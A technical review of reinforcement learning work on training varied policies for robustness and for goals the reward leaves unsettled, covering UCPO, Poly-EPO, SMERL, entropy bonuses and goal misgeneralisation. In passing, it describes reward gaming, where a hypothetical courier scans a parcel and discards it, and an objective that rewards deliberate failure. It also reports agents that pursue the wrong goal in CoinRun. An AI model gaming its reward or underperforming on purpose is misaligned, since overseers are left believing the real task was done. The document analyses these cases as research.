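| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

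The abstract reports a gain of up to 10 points at pass@64 on AIME24, a 30-problem competition. That gain was for the second model, which solved three more problems. Qwen2.5-7B gained more, at 13 points, or four problems. An existing method that adds an entropy-based bonus to the advantages matched UCPO on AIME24 for the second model and beat it by one problem for the third. UCPO improves on GRPO fairly consistently, but only slightly on other remedies.

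There is also some direct evidence that UCPO increases variety. On average, 22% of the mathematical expressions in a correct answer appeared in no other correct answer, compared with 18% for GRPO. But UCPO's weights depend on the probability of the exact text, so an unusual wording of a common method also counts as rare. Increasing τ does not solve this, and at τ = 0.5, average pass@64 on four of the benchmarks fell slightly below GRPO's.

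### Scoring several answers together

A polychromic objective gives a single score to a group of attempts:

score = average reward × diversity

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) scores attempts in groups, and a group needs both success and diversity to score well. Diversity is the fraction of attempts that differ, or zero if they are all the same. Every attempt in a group receives the same credit, so a failed attempt can earn credit by being different.

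The researchers tested the method on small grid worlds, where attempts counted as different if the agent visited different sets of rooms. They generated eight attempts from selected points and scored them in groups of four. On a task of picking up objects, the method succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative. On another, it succeeded 47 per cent of the time, about the same as the best alternative. When the task was to find triangles in a network, the method found more distinct triangles than PPO, but slightly fewer of its answers were valid.

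Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, adapt the idea to language models. A second language model acts as a judge and sorts the answers by reasoning strategy. Diversity is the number of strategies in a group divided by the number of answers. Sampling many separate groups would be expensive, so the algorithm reuses the same answers:

1. Sample N answers to a question and have the judge sort them.
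2. Form groups of n from these answers. For example, eight answers contain 70 different groups of four.
3. Score each group and subtract the average score of all the groups.
4. Give each answer the average result of the groups that contain it.

Orney and colleagues prove that using this result as the advantage gives an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient, up to a constant factor.

For example, suppose two answers use method 1 correctly, one uses method 2 correctly, and one uses method 3 and is wrong. With groups of two, the pair that shares method 1 scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A pair with methods 1 and 2 scores 1, and any pair with the wrong answer scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The average of the six pairs is 0.67. The two answers that use method 1 each get an advantage of 0, the one that uses method 2 gets +0.17, and the wrong one gets −0.17.

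The score also counts variety among wrong answers, so a model can score higher by sometimes failing. Suppose a question has only one correct method and every wrong answer uses a different method. With groups of four, the expected score is P − 0.75P², where P is the success rate. The score peaks at 0.33 when the model succeeds two thirds of the time, and is 0.25 when it always succeeds. Orney and colleagues intend novel failures to earn some credit because they may lead to new solutions, but the incentive to fail remains even when there are no new solutions to find.

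In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, Poly-EPO improved pass@k on mathematics tests by up to 20 per cent. Models trained with GRPO, or with GRPO plus a diversity bonus for each answer, did worse than the untrained model at about 32 attempts or more. During training, the number of strategies among correct answers rose with Poly-EPO but eventually fell with GRPO. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the judge that counted the strategies was the same one that Poly-EPO trained the model to satisfy.

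### Why best-of-n training does not secure variety

Best-of-n training also scores answers as a group, but counts only the best one. If the reward is fixed, a model that always gives the same highest-reward answer gets the maximum score every time, so a deterministic policy is still optimal.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected score is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient of P multiplied by n(1 − P)^(n−1). This factor changes the speed of training on each question but not its direction. With exact gradients, the courier therefore has the same split between A and B as under ordinary training at any given success rate. Reaching a high success rate takes much longer, so a run of fixed length may keep more variety.

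Best-of-n does favour variety when the agent cannot tell which answer is right. Suppose one of two roads is closed, with equal odds, and a courier plans four attempts without knowing which. A courier who always goes north gets through half the time, while one who tosses a coin before each attempt gets through at least once 94 per cent of the time. A language model facing a question it cannot reliably solve is in a similar position, so best-of-n training can help it explore.

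The experiments fit this account. In Lochab and colleagues' comparison, best-of-n training raised the smallest model's average pass@64 from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent but lowered its single-attempt accuracy from 41.8 to 35.1 per cent. MaxRL, which combines best-of-n objectives for several values of n, kept pass@32 on the AMC mathematics competition at 85 per cent, whereas Dr. GRPO lowered it to 77 per cent. In ModeBench, however, MaxRL reduced the variety of the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions on at least four of the five tasks.

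### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Models trained | Who or what decides that answers differ | Accuracy compared with ordinary training | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (d'Aliberti and colleagues) | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | a program written for each task | usually higher | 2.4% more training time in the smallest model |
| UCPO (Lochab and colleagues) | 1.5 to 7 billion | the probability of the exact text | 2 points lower in the smallest model, level in the others | almost none |
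| Polychromic PPO (Hamid and colleagues) | small networks in grid worlds and a triangle task | a rule about rooms or points visited | mostly similar or higher | extra attempts from intermediate states |
| Poly-EPO (Orney and colleagues) | 4 billion | a language model | similar or higher when the most common of several answers counts | a judge for every set of answers |

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay directly with UCPO and several other remedies on their smallest model. Relative to Dr. GRPO, replay with MaxRL raised average pairwise diversity by 0.32. GAPO, which gives more weight to solutions that are rare within a group, raised it by 0.23, and UCPO barely changed it. But the same researchers designed both the benchmark and the replay method, and they did not tune the other methods for these tasks. Replay and GAPO also used the benchmark's own definition of a solution in training,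 while UCPO did not.

The measured gain can depend heavily on which solutions count as different. For example, 18 divided by 3 is 6, so the divisors 3 and 6 could be treated as the same solution. When the researchers counted such pairs as one, replay's gain at the second level fell from 0.43 extra solutions per eight attempts to 0.08.

None of these studies trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and the evidence that replay preserves several solutions comes mainly from short puzzles. On ordinary mathematics tests, where the checker evaluates only the final answer, replay can store just one solution per question. It still raised pass@32 above Dr. GRPO's on all six tests, for example from 77 to 85 per cent on AMC. Replaying old successes can therefore help a model solve more problems, but these results don't show that the model kept several ways of solving each one.

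## When does a set of policies withstand change better than one policy, and when is one enough?

A set of policies withstands a change better than one policy if at least one member still works and the agent can find it, usually by trying each in turn. Without that search, spreading choices over several good policies improves the worst case but not necessarily the average. One policy is enough when the task is stable, when the agent gets only one attempt, or when training can cover the likely changes.

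### One of four answers stops working

Suppose a language model knows four correct answers to a question, and a later change makes one of them wrong. A model that gives all four equally often is still right 75 per cent of the time, whichever answer fails, while a model that always gives the same answer is never right if that answer fails and always right otherwise. Lochab and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that if a change disables up to s of m correct answers, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over them keeps a success rate of at least 1 − s/m, and every other policy has a lower success rate in the worst case. The worst case is losing the s most common answers, which together have more than s/m of the probability unless the spread is even.

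The theorem doesn't cover average success. If each of the four answers is equally likely to fail, a model that always repeats one of them also has an average success rate of 75 per cent, because its answer fails one time in four. When some answers are safer than others, an even spread can do worse than a single answer. For example, if roadworks close the north road on 1 per cent of days and the south road on 20 per cent, a courier who always goes north gets through 99 per cent of the time, while one who tosses a coin gets through 89.5 per cent of the time.

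A second attempt helps more if the agent can detect that the first one failed. When one of the four answers is disabled, a model that tries them in turn needs at most two attempts. A model that picks at random each time, with equal probability, succeeds within two attempts 94 per cent of the time. A model that has learned only the disabled answer never recovers.

### How SMERL trains a set to search

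Kumar and colleagues designed Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL) for this kind of search. It trains a latent-conditioned policy in a single, unchanging environment:

1. An ordinary soft actor-critic agent supplies an estimate of the best return.
2. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one of five values of the extra input, z, with equal probability.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses which z the agent has.
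4. The agent always receives the task reward. If its return is within ε of the estimated best, it also receives α times a diversity reward, ln q(z|s) − ln p(z). Here q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true z, and p(z) is 1/5.
5. The algorithm updates the policy using the combined reward and trains the discriminator to guess better.

The diversity reward is ln 5, or 1.61, when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct courier, and zero when it assigns all five the same probability. All five couriers look alike at the depot, so they get no bonus there. A courier who is the only one to use the north road gets the full bonus on that road. The threshold in step 4 prevents the agent from getting a bonus for behavior that is unusual but loses parcels.

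After a change, the agent runs each of the five policies for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. In these tests, each policy took its average action instead of sampling one. The policies were therefore deterministic, and any benefit of using a set came from the differences between them.

### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues define a robustness set of changed environments that meet two conditions:

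1. The best policy for the changed environment has a return in the training environment within ε of the best possible there.
2. That policy produces the same trajectories in both environments.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and roadworks close the north road. Route B is now the best. It also earns 1.0 in the original city and follows the same streets before and after the closure, so both conditions hold. If the only open route were D, the first condition would fail, because D earns nothing in the original city. If ice covered every road, the second condition would fail, because the best policy would brake early, and the same braking on a dry road would stop the van short of the junction.

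Every near-optimal deterministic policy is the best one for some environment in this set, and every environment in the set has a best policy that is near-optimal in training. An agent that had learned all the near-optimal policies would therefore have a best policy for every environment in the set. But the proof that SMERL's objective produces such a collection assumes at least as many values of z as there are near-optimal policies. There can be millions of these policies, and the experiments used five values of z.

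### Five policies and five trials

The researchers tested SMERL on three simulated robots: a "half-cheetah" that had to reach a goal, and a walker and a hopper that had to keep up a target speed. They placed an obstacle in the robot's path, pushed one joint for a few time steps, or disabled some motors for up to 100 steps. They trained each method three times. In all nine combinations of robot and change, SMERL did at least as well as soft actor-critic with one policy.

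That comparison gives SMERL five trials, unlike the single policy. The fairer baseline is soft actor-critic with five latent-conditioned policies, which had the same five trials but no diversity reward. SMERL did at least as well as this baseline too. The baseline beat the single policy in eight of the nine combinations, so part of the benefit comes from having several trials.

Two other baselines also had five tries. One trained for diversity alone and rarely solved the task. The other added the diversity reward without a threshold and beat SMERL when the walker's motors failed. A single policy trained against an adversary had only one try. It did better than ordinary soft actor-critic with pushes and motor failures but worse with obstacles.

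The next table gives the half-cheetah's returns under pushes of increasing force, from one training run. Returns are negative because the reward function penalizes the robot's distance from the goal.

| Force | Policy that was best in training | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72.3 | −72.3 | −91.2 |
| 100 | −83.8 | −83.8 | −92.2 |
| 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 | −528.1 |
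| 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 | −709.3 |
| 700 | −913.9 | −769.7 | −1,088.1 |
| 900 | −1,282.5 | −1,238.3 | −1,291.9 |

At a force of 300, the policy that was best in training scored −424.1, while another scored −222.7. But at every force, choosing a policy at random would on average have been worse than keeping the one that was best in training, so the gain came from testing the policies to find the better one. At a force of 300, trying all five once gives a total score 520 lower than running the training-best policy five times. The better policy then gains 201 per episode, which makes up the loss after three more episodes, provided that a bad trial, such as the one that scored −1,238.7, does no lasting damage.

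Results for the other robots and changes varied. When the half-cheetah met an obstacle, the policy that did best in training was still the best at every obstacle height, so the other policies added nothing. The hopper is the clearest example in SMERL's favour. Under the strongest push, the return of its best policy from training fell from 664 to 191, while another policy scored 635, about the same as it had without a push. Kumar and colleagues list the returns of all five policies in 30 changed environments, and the best policy from training was still the best in 16 of them.

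Kumar and colleagues also chose ε and α by testing candidate values on one of the changed environments, the half-cheetah with a low obstacle. A user who cannot foresee the change could not do this, and the results were sensitive to ε. A conference reviewer suspected that the test environments favored the method and asked what it gained over training on varied environments, a comparison the experiments do not include.

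An agent that tries each policy only once can also pick the wrong one when success depends partly on chance. Suppose that after a change one policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other four succeed half the time. If the agent tries each once and picks at random among those that succeeded, it picks the best policy only 35 per cent of the time, and its later success rate averages 64 per cent.

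### Later tests of the idea

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) compared eight methods of learning varied policies, including two versions of SMERL, partly by how well the policies adapted to changed tasks. Quality-diversity methods did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods and were less sensitive to their settings. No method was close to optimal in every environment. The more recent *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* reports that its method adapted better than the baselines in five changed environments.

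Fu and colleagues had less success with their own versions of SMERL and DOMiNO, neither of which produced much variety. DOMiNO's diversity score was 0.01, and SMERL performed comparably. They built SMERL on PPO instead of soft actor-critic, so this was not an exact replication. Several groups have found that a varied set of policies can help after a change, but SMERL does not reliably produce one without careful tuning, as the robot tests of Zahavy and colleagues had already suggested.

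### Does an entropy bonus make a policy robust?

An agent trained with an entropy bonus already varies its actions, so it may get past a new obstacle without any search. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove one result about changes in rewards and another about changes in dynamics (what actions lead to).

The result about rewards is easiest to see for a single choice with an entropy weight of 1. Suppose an adversary can replace each reward r_i with a new reward r′_i, within a budget ε:

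ln Σ exp(r_i − r′_i) ≤ ε

The lowest expected reward the adversary can force is the original expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus ε, so maximising reward plus entropy also maximises the worst case. Suppose the courier chooses between A and B, which both earn 1, and ε is ln 2. A courier who tosses a fair coin is guaranteed an expected reward of 1 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 1, while one who always takes A is guaranteed only 0.31. The adversary's budget is unusual, though, because lowering A's reward to 0.5 requires raising B's to at least 2.05.

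For changed dynamics, the guarantee applies to a different reward from the one used in training. To be robust for a positive reward r over T steps, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward:

(1/T) ln r + the entropy of the next state

Eysenbach and Levine prove that the entropy-regularised objective with this pessimistic reward is a lower bound on performance under the worst dynamics in a certain set. Raising the bound helps, but it may not find the policy with the best worst-case performance. The reward is also hard to compute without a good model of the environment, unless the environment is equally random everywhere. The set of dynamics is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a small entropy bonus may offer little protection.

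The theorem's measure of change also excludes the simplest kind of obstacle, one that makes a previously possible transition impossible. The measure compares the old and new probabilities of each transition, and it becomes infinite in this case. If the north road was always open and is now always closed, the change falls outside the set however large the budget. The theorem is better suited to gradual changes, such as a road that becomes more slippery.

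In one experiment, a simulated robot arm with an entropy-regularised policy had learned to push a puck along many routes, and it often got the puck around a new barrier, while a deterministic policy almost always hit the barrier. In another, a robot had to insert a peg after an adversary had moved the hole. Both kinds of policy nearly always succeeded when the hole moved slightly, but only the entropy-regularised one succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that.

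In a navigation task, adding constant noise to a deterministic policy got the agent around a new obstacle but also into areas with heavy penalties. The entropy-regularised policy was more precise near those areas and varied its path elsewhere. In another task, the researchers moved a puck partway through an episode, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the larger shifts.

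### When an entropy bonus misleads

A large entropy weight can make an agent avoid situations that require precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. At the start, half of the possible actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, only a tenth of the actions earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

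The policy that earns the most reward goes to the good state and then keeps to a tenth of the actions. This restriction lowers entropy by ln 10, or about 2.30, which is more than the reward difference of 2 between the two states. With an entropy weight of 1, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy therefore goes to the bad state about 58 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic centred its choices on the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. An entropy weight below about 0.87 would make the good state the more likely choice.

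Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add such traps to any task with continuous actions. The traps leave the best policy unchanged but can make the entropy-regularised optimum follow any distribution in a chosen state. More training would not help, because the problem is in the objective. But each trap depends on the entropy weight, so the proof does not show that every weight fails on a given task.

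A similar pattern appeared in simulated robots. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. As the vehicle began to leave its path, the PPO policy braked and steered back, while the soft actor-critic policy kept driving away from the path. Soft actor-critic did better on three other tasks, including the hopper, where the entropy bonus helped it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution.

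To test whether the entropy bonus caused the failures, Zhang and colleagues trained a second estimate of each action's value without the bonus, and used it wherever the two estimates differed greatly. This largely corrected the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is good evidence that the bonus was responsible. However, they do not consider the fix practical for large problems. SMERL as published also uses soft actor-critic, so it could have the same difficulty on tasks that need precise control.

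### The case for one deterministic policy

In a known, stable and fully visible task, no set of policies can beat the best deterministic policy. A single deterministic policy can also handle more than one route. For example, a courier who can see the roadworks can follow the rule "north if it is open, otherwise south". A set is useful only if the single policy cannot observe the change or has not learned how to respond to it.

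But designers often cannot be sure that a task will stay the same. Keeping alternative policies does not reduce return while nothing changes, since the agent can use its best policy and try the others only when performance drops.

A second argument is that some agents cannot retry. A robot that breaks when it falls cannot try five policies, and the half-cheetah results show that choosing an untested policy can be worse than keeping the one originally preferred. This argument holds unless the agent can choose without trying the policies, for example by using a map of closed roads or simulating the new conditions.

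Training time is a weaker objection to learning a set of policies when simulation is fast. SMERL needs an ordinary agent to be trained first, but its own training on the walker and hopper took about six hours, the same as soft actor-critic. Chalumeau and colleagues report that quality-diversity methods can need a hundred times as many interactions as reinforcement learning, although a fast simulator let them run any of their experiments in two hours. That many interactions could be impractical on a physical robot.

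A deterministic policy is also easier to predict than one that draws a new action at every step. It takes the same action whenever a state recurs, so people working nearby can learn what to expect and engineers can reproduce a fault. A set of deterministic policies keeps most of this advantage if people know which one is running.

The strongest practical argument for a single policy is that it needs less testing. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one episode in 1,000. One policy needs 2,995 test episodes without a failure. If all five policies in a set have to meet this standard with the same overall confidence, each needs about 4,600, or about 23,000 in total.

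Testing a random mixture as a whole takes only 2,995 episodes but may miss rare behaviours. A behaviour that appears in 1 episode in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of being missed. A developer could reduce the amount of testing by allowing the alternative policies only in emergencies and holding them to a less demanding standard, but would still have to test the switch from one policy to another.

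### Training one policy on many environments

If designers know roughly what might change, they can vary it during training. This is called domain randomisation, and it usually produces one policy trained with varying weight, friction or sensor delay, for example.

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without variation stayed upright in simulation about as often as one trained with it, but on the physical bicycle, policies trained without variation fell over immediately because of strong vibrations. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists other successes with varied training, including a quadrotor that flew after training only in simulation and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. It also describes a four-legged robot for which variation was not enough until the researchers improved their model of its motors.

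A policy trained under varied conditions may still fail outside the range it was trained on. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that training on too wide a range can make a policy cautious and imprecise even under normal conditions. It recommends measuring the robot accurately first, then varying only what remains uncertain.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks: PPO, soft actor-critic and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model of the environment. They trained each algorithm without variation and with four ranges of variation. The narrowest range changed the robot's mass by up to 15 per cent, and the widest went from half to 1.8 times the normal mass.

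All three algorithms could benefit from variation, and none was consistently better than the others. The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic therefore did not make it reliably more robust, at least at its standard settings. Wider ranges of variation did not always help, even when they included the test conditions. On one task, the narrowest range worked well even though it excluded the test conditions. Hamed and colleagues used only the best training run for each setting, so a typical run might do worse.

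Varied training can also help with changes that were absent from the training. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a language model with 3 billion parameters learned to use software tools in deliberately disturbed environments. Compared with training on clean tasks, this reduced the performance loss from runtime errors by about 27 per cent, even though the training included no such errors. *AgentRobustBench* attributes the improvement to a greater tendency to retry. Training on disturbances did not help the model choose between tools with the same name.

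These results favour one policy when designers can foresee the kind of change, or can at least simulate something similar. Kumar and colleagues train a set because designers often cannot. Designers can also combine the two approaches by training a set of policies on varied environments.

### Why a whole set can fail at once

Policies trained in the same environment may take different routes but depend on the same assumptions. If the north and south roads both lead to the same bridge, closing the bridge stops every courier. A set of bicycle policies trained without vibrations might include several ways of riding that all end in a fall when the bicycle vibrates. In a latent-conditioned policy, the members also share most of one network, so an unfamiliar sensor input may cause the same error in all of them.

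SMERL's diversity reward does not address this, because it depends on which states the policies visit, not on what each one relies on to work. Under the strongest push, all five half-cheetah policies scored between −1,238 and −1,425. The robustness set's second condition excludes many such failures, because a change to how every action works usually alters every trajectory.

Having many policies can give a false sense of safety. Suppose each of five policies fails under 20 per cent of possible changes. If the failures were independent, all five would fail under the same change only about once in 3,000 changes. But if half of each policy's failures come from a weakness that all five share, the whole set fails under at least 10 per cent of changes, and adding more policies with the same weakness cannot lower that figure. Training the policies in different simulators, or giving them different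 sensors, would address a shared weakness more directly than rewarding them for taking different routes.

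## Can a set of policies make up for a reward that leaves the goal unsettled?

A set of policies can include the behaviour a designer wants even when the reward does not single it out. But picking that behaviour from the set takes information beyond the reward, such as a person's choice, a second reward, or the results of trying policies until one succeeds.

### Three reasons for a tie

Suppose the north and south roads both earn the courier a reward of 1.0. If the designer is indifferent between them, either will do, and a second policy is only a backup. But the reward may be underspecified, meaning that it omits something the designer cares about. If the south road passes a school that vans should avoid, for example, the courier should go north, even though both roads earn the same reward.

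The reward may also be wrong. Suppose it is given for scanning the parcel rather than delivering it. Then a courier who scans the parcel at the depot and throws it away earns as much as one who delivers it, or more if the reward also favours speed.

A learning algorithm can receive exactly the same numbers in all three cases, so it has no way to tell them apart.

### Policies that tie in training and diverge afterwards

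Differences between solutions that score equally well can stay hidden until conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained the same models with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. The retrained models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on new kinds of data.

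*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that remain competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same return. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

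The reward in this game was correct and would have separated the two goals on any level with the coin elsewhere, but the choice of training levels left the goal unsettled. Placing the coin at random on just 2 per cent of those levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar fix, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find it wherever it was. A maze needed more variation, because agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept heading there until the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

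Training several agents and comparing them would not have revealed the mistake, because Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals across random seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found more variety when they trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most of them strongly preferred the gem. When it was green, many preferred the line and others the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed.

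Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to the way computers store images, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel, and the reward did not settle which. Some solutions were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, a set of ten agents trained from random seeds would include such an agent only about 2 per cent of the time.

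*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) explains why such an agent might need more than one plan. An agent trained in a limited number of environments cannot be sure how a new one works, so even a fully visible task becomes one with hidden information, called an epistemic POMDP. In a shorter account of the same work, *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) argues that this makes generalisation harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction. For example, a courier in an unfamiliar district may face two gates, one of them locked. A courier who always tries the left gate may never get through, but one who tries the right gate next will, and one who picks at random will eventually. The researchers proposed training an ensemble of policies, which improved results on unseen levels of Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun.

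A more recent approach trains an agent to minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's return in an environment and the best possible return there. Suppose the coin is away from the end on one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average, so training that only approximately maximises expected return may still produce such an agent. But its regret on that one level can be the entire reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected return, but not when it minimises worst-case regret. In grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on varied levels, though they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

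This approach produces a single policy, and it works when the reward is correct and at least one training level distinguishes the goals. It cannot make up for something missing from the reward. If the reward omits the school, for example, driving past it causes no regret on any level.

### Which sets of policies can a reward single out?

A designer cannot always avoid the problem by writing a reward that accepts exactly the right policies, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider two standards for such a reward. Under the equal standard, all acceptable policies share the best expected return and every other policy earns less. Under the range standard, acceptable policies may earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy.

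Suppose the courier makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, each by the north or south road. To spread the traffic, the designer wants the courier to use each road once, in either order. The reward for a trip can depend on the time of day and the road. The returns of the two acceptable policies, north–south and south–north, add up to the sum of the four possible trip rewards. The returns of north–north and south–south add up to the same sum. If both acceptable policies have the best return V, the returns of the two unacceptable ones must also total 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. The equal totals also rule out the range standard. A reward for the afternoon that depended on the morning's road would work, but an ordinary reward can depend only on the current state and action, so the designer would have to add the morning's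 road to the state.

The range standard can succeed where the equal standard fails. Suppose there are two trips a day and the designer accepts the south road for at most one of them. If each northern trip earns 0.5 and each southern trip 0.4, the four possible days earn 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and a margin of 0.1 admits only the three acceptable days. For those three to earn the same amount, north and south would have to earn the same on each trip, but then a day with two southern trips would also earn that amount and be admitted.

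Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Rewards could express only some of the sets, though more of them under the range standard than under the equal standard. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose, but the result suggests that designers who want a varied set are the least likely to find a reward for exactly that set.

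There is also an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the designer has to know the environment and list the acceptable policies first. Even if a suitable reward exists for the same set of policies in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

Other ways of stating goals have different limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies that linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually reach the door", can express but ordinary rewards cannot, even with an added regularisation term such as an entropy bonus. But when neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, the logic can only divide policies into two categories, so it cannot put three policies in a strict order.

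### Guessing without memory

Some uncertainty about the goal can justify acting at random. Suppose the label on a parcel is smudged, and the courier believes with probability 0.8 that it belongs at the first house and 0.2 that it belongs at the second. The courier tries one house a day until the parcel reaches its owner.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, work out the best policy for an agent that must use the same probabilities every time. If the courier picks the first house with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed when that house is right and 1/(1 − p) when the other is. The expected number of attempts is therefore

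0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/p² = 0.2/(1 − p)². Taking square roots gives p/(1 − p) = √(0.8/0.2) = 2, so the courier should pick the first house two thirds of the time. In general, the best probability of picking each option is proportional to the square root of the believed probability that it is right.

| How the courier chooses | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| always the first house | infinite |
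| first house 80% of the time | 2.0 |
| first house 50% of the time | 2.0 |
| first house two thirds of the time | 1.8 |
| first house, then the second if that fails | 1.2 |

The courier in the last row does best without randomness, by remembering that the first attempt failed, which gives an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts. The square-root rule is therefore a rule for agents with no memory. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that assuming no memory is a strong assumption, and defend it as realistic when failing tells the agent nothing about the true task. But in their model only one option is right, so each failure rules an option out. The assumption fits better when separate copies of an agent make attempts and cannot share the results.

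An entropy bonus can produce the square-root rule. At temperature 1, an entropy-regularised agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(reward), so it follows the rule if each reward is half the logarithm of the belief in that option. In tasks with several steps, some policy must also be able to produce the target distribution. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that entropy-regularised learning always solves some problem of this kind, which could explain why it works well in practice.

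However, it may solve a problem that nobody has. An agent with ordinary rewards acts as if the probability that each option is the one the designer wants were proportional to exp(2 × reward). For the courier's four original routes, that implies a 5 per cent chance that the designer wants route D, on which the parcel never arrives. Nobody chose that figure, which comes from the scale of the rewards.

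### Rewards chosen by an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine's second result is an earlier version of their 2021 theorem about changed rewards. Suppose one option earns 2 and another earns 1. An adversary chooses a probability q, then adds ln(1/q) to the first reward and ln(1/(1 − q)) to the second. If the agent always takes the first option, the adversary sets q to 1, which adds nothing to the first reward and leaves the agent with 2. An entropy-regularised agent takes the first option 73 per cent of the time. The adversary then does best by setting q to 0.73, which makes both options worth 2.31, so the agent is guaranteed that much.

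The adversary in this version can only raise rewards, and Eysenbach and Levine point out that every reward in the set is "easier" than the original. The guarantee therefore covers a designer who has underrated some options, but not one who has overrated them. (The 2021 version also allows for some lowered rewards.) Raising the temperature shrinks the set of rewards that the guarantee covers.

### Several attempts at an uncertain goal

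GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, consider attempts that the agent makes together instead of in turn. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over several. In its main form, it scores a policy as follows:

1. Draw n answers independently from the policy.
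2. For each possible reward function, take the highest reward that any of the answers earns.
3. Average these results, weighting each reward function by its probability.

With the smudged label and two attempts, the score is the chance that at least one attempt reaches the right house:

0.8 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.2 × (1 − p²)

This is highest at p = 0.8. The training rule, which credits an attempt only with what the group would lose without it, leads to the same answer. If both attempts go to the first house, neither gets any credit. If one goes to each house, the attempt at the first house gets 0.8 and the attempt at the second gets 0.2. The average credit is therefore 0.8 × (1 − p) for an attempt at the first house and 0.2 × p for one at the second, and these are equal when p = 0.8.

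GX-Chen and colleagues give a general formula for the best probabilities when each reward function accepts one distinct answer. For the smudged label, it gives:

| Attempts | Best probability for the first house | Chance of success | Chance if always the first house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 84% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 91% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 98% | 80% |

With a single attempt, the score is the average reward, so always choosing the more likely house is best. Uncertainty about the goal therefore justifies randomising only if the policy gets several attempts and is scored on the best one. Best-of-n training on one fixed reward has several attempts but no uncertainty about the goal, so a deterministic policy is still optimal.

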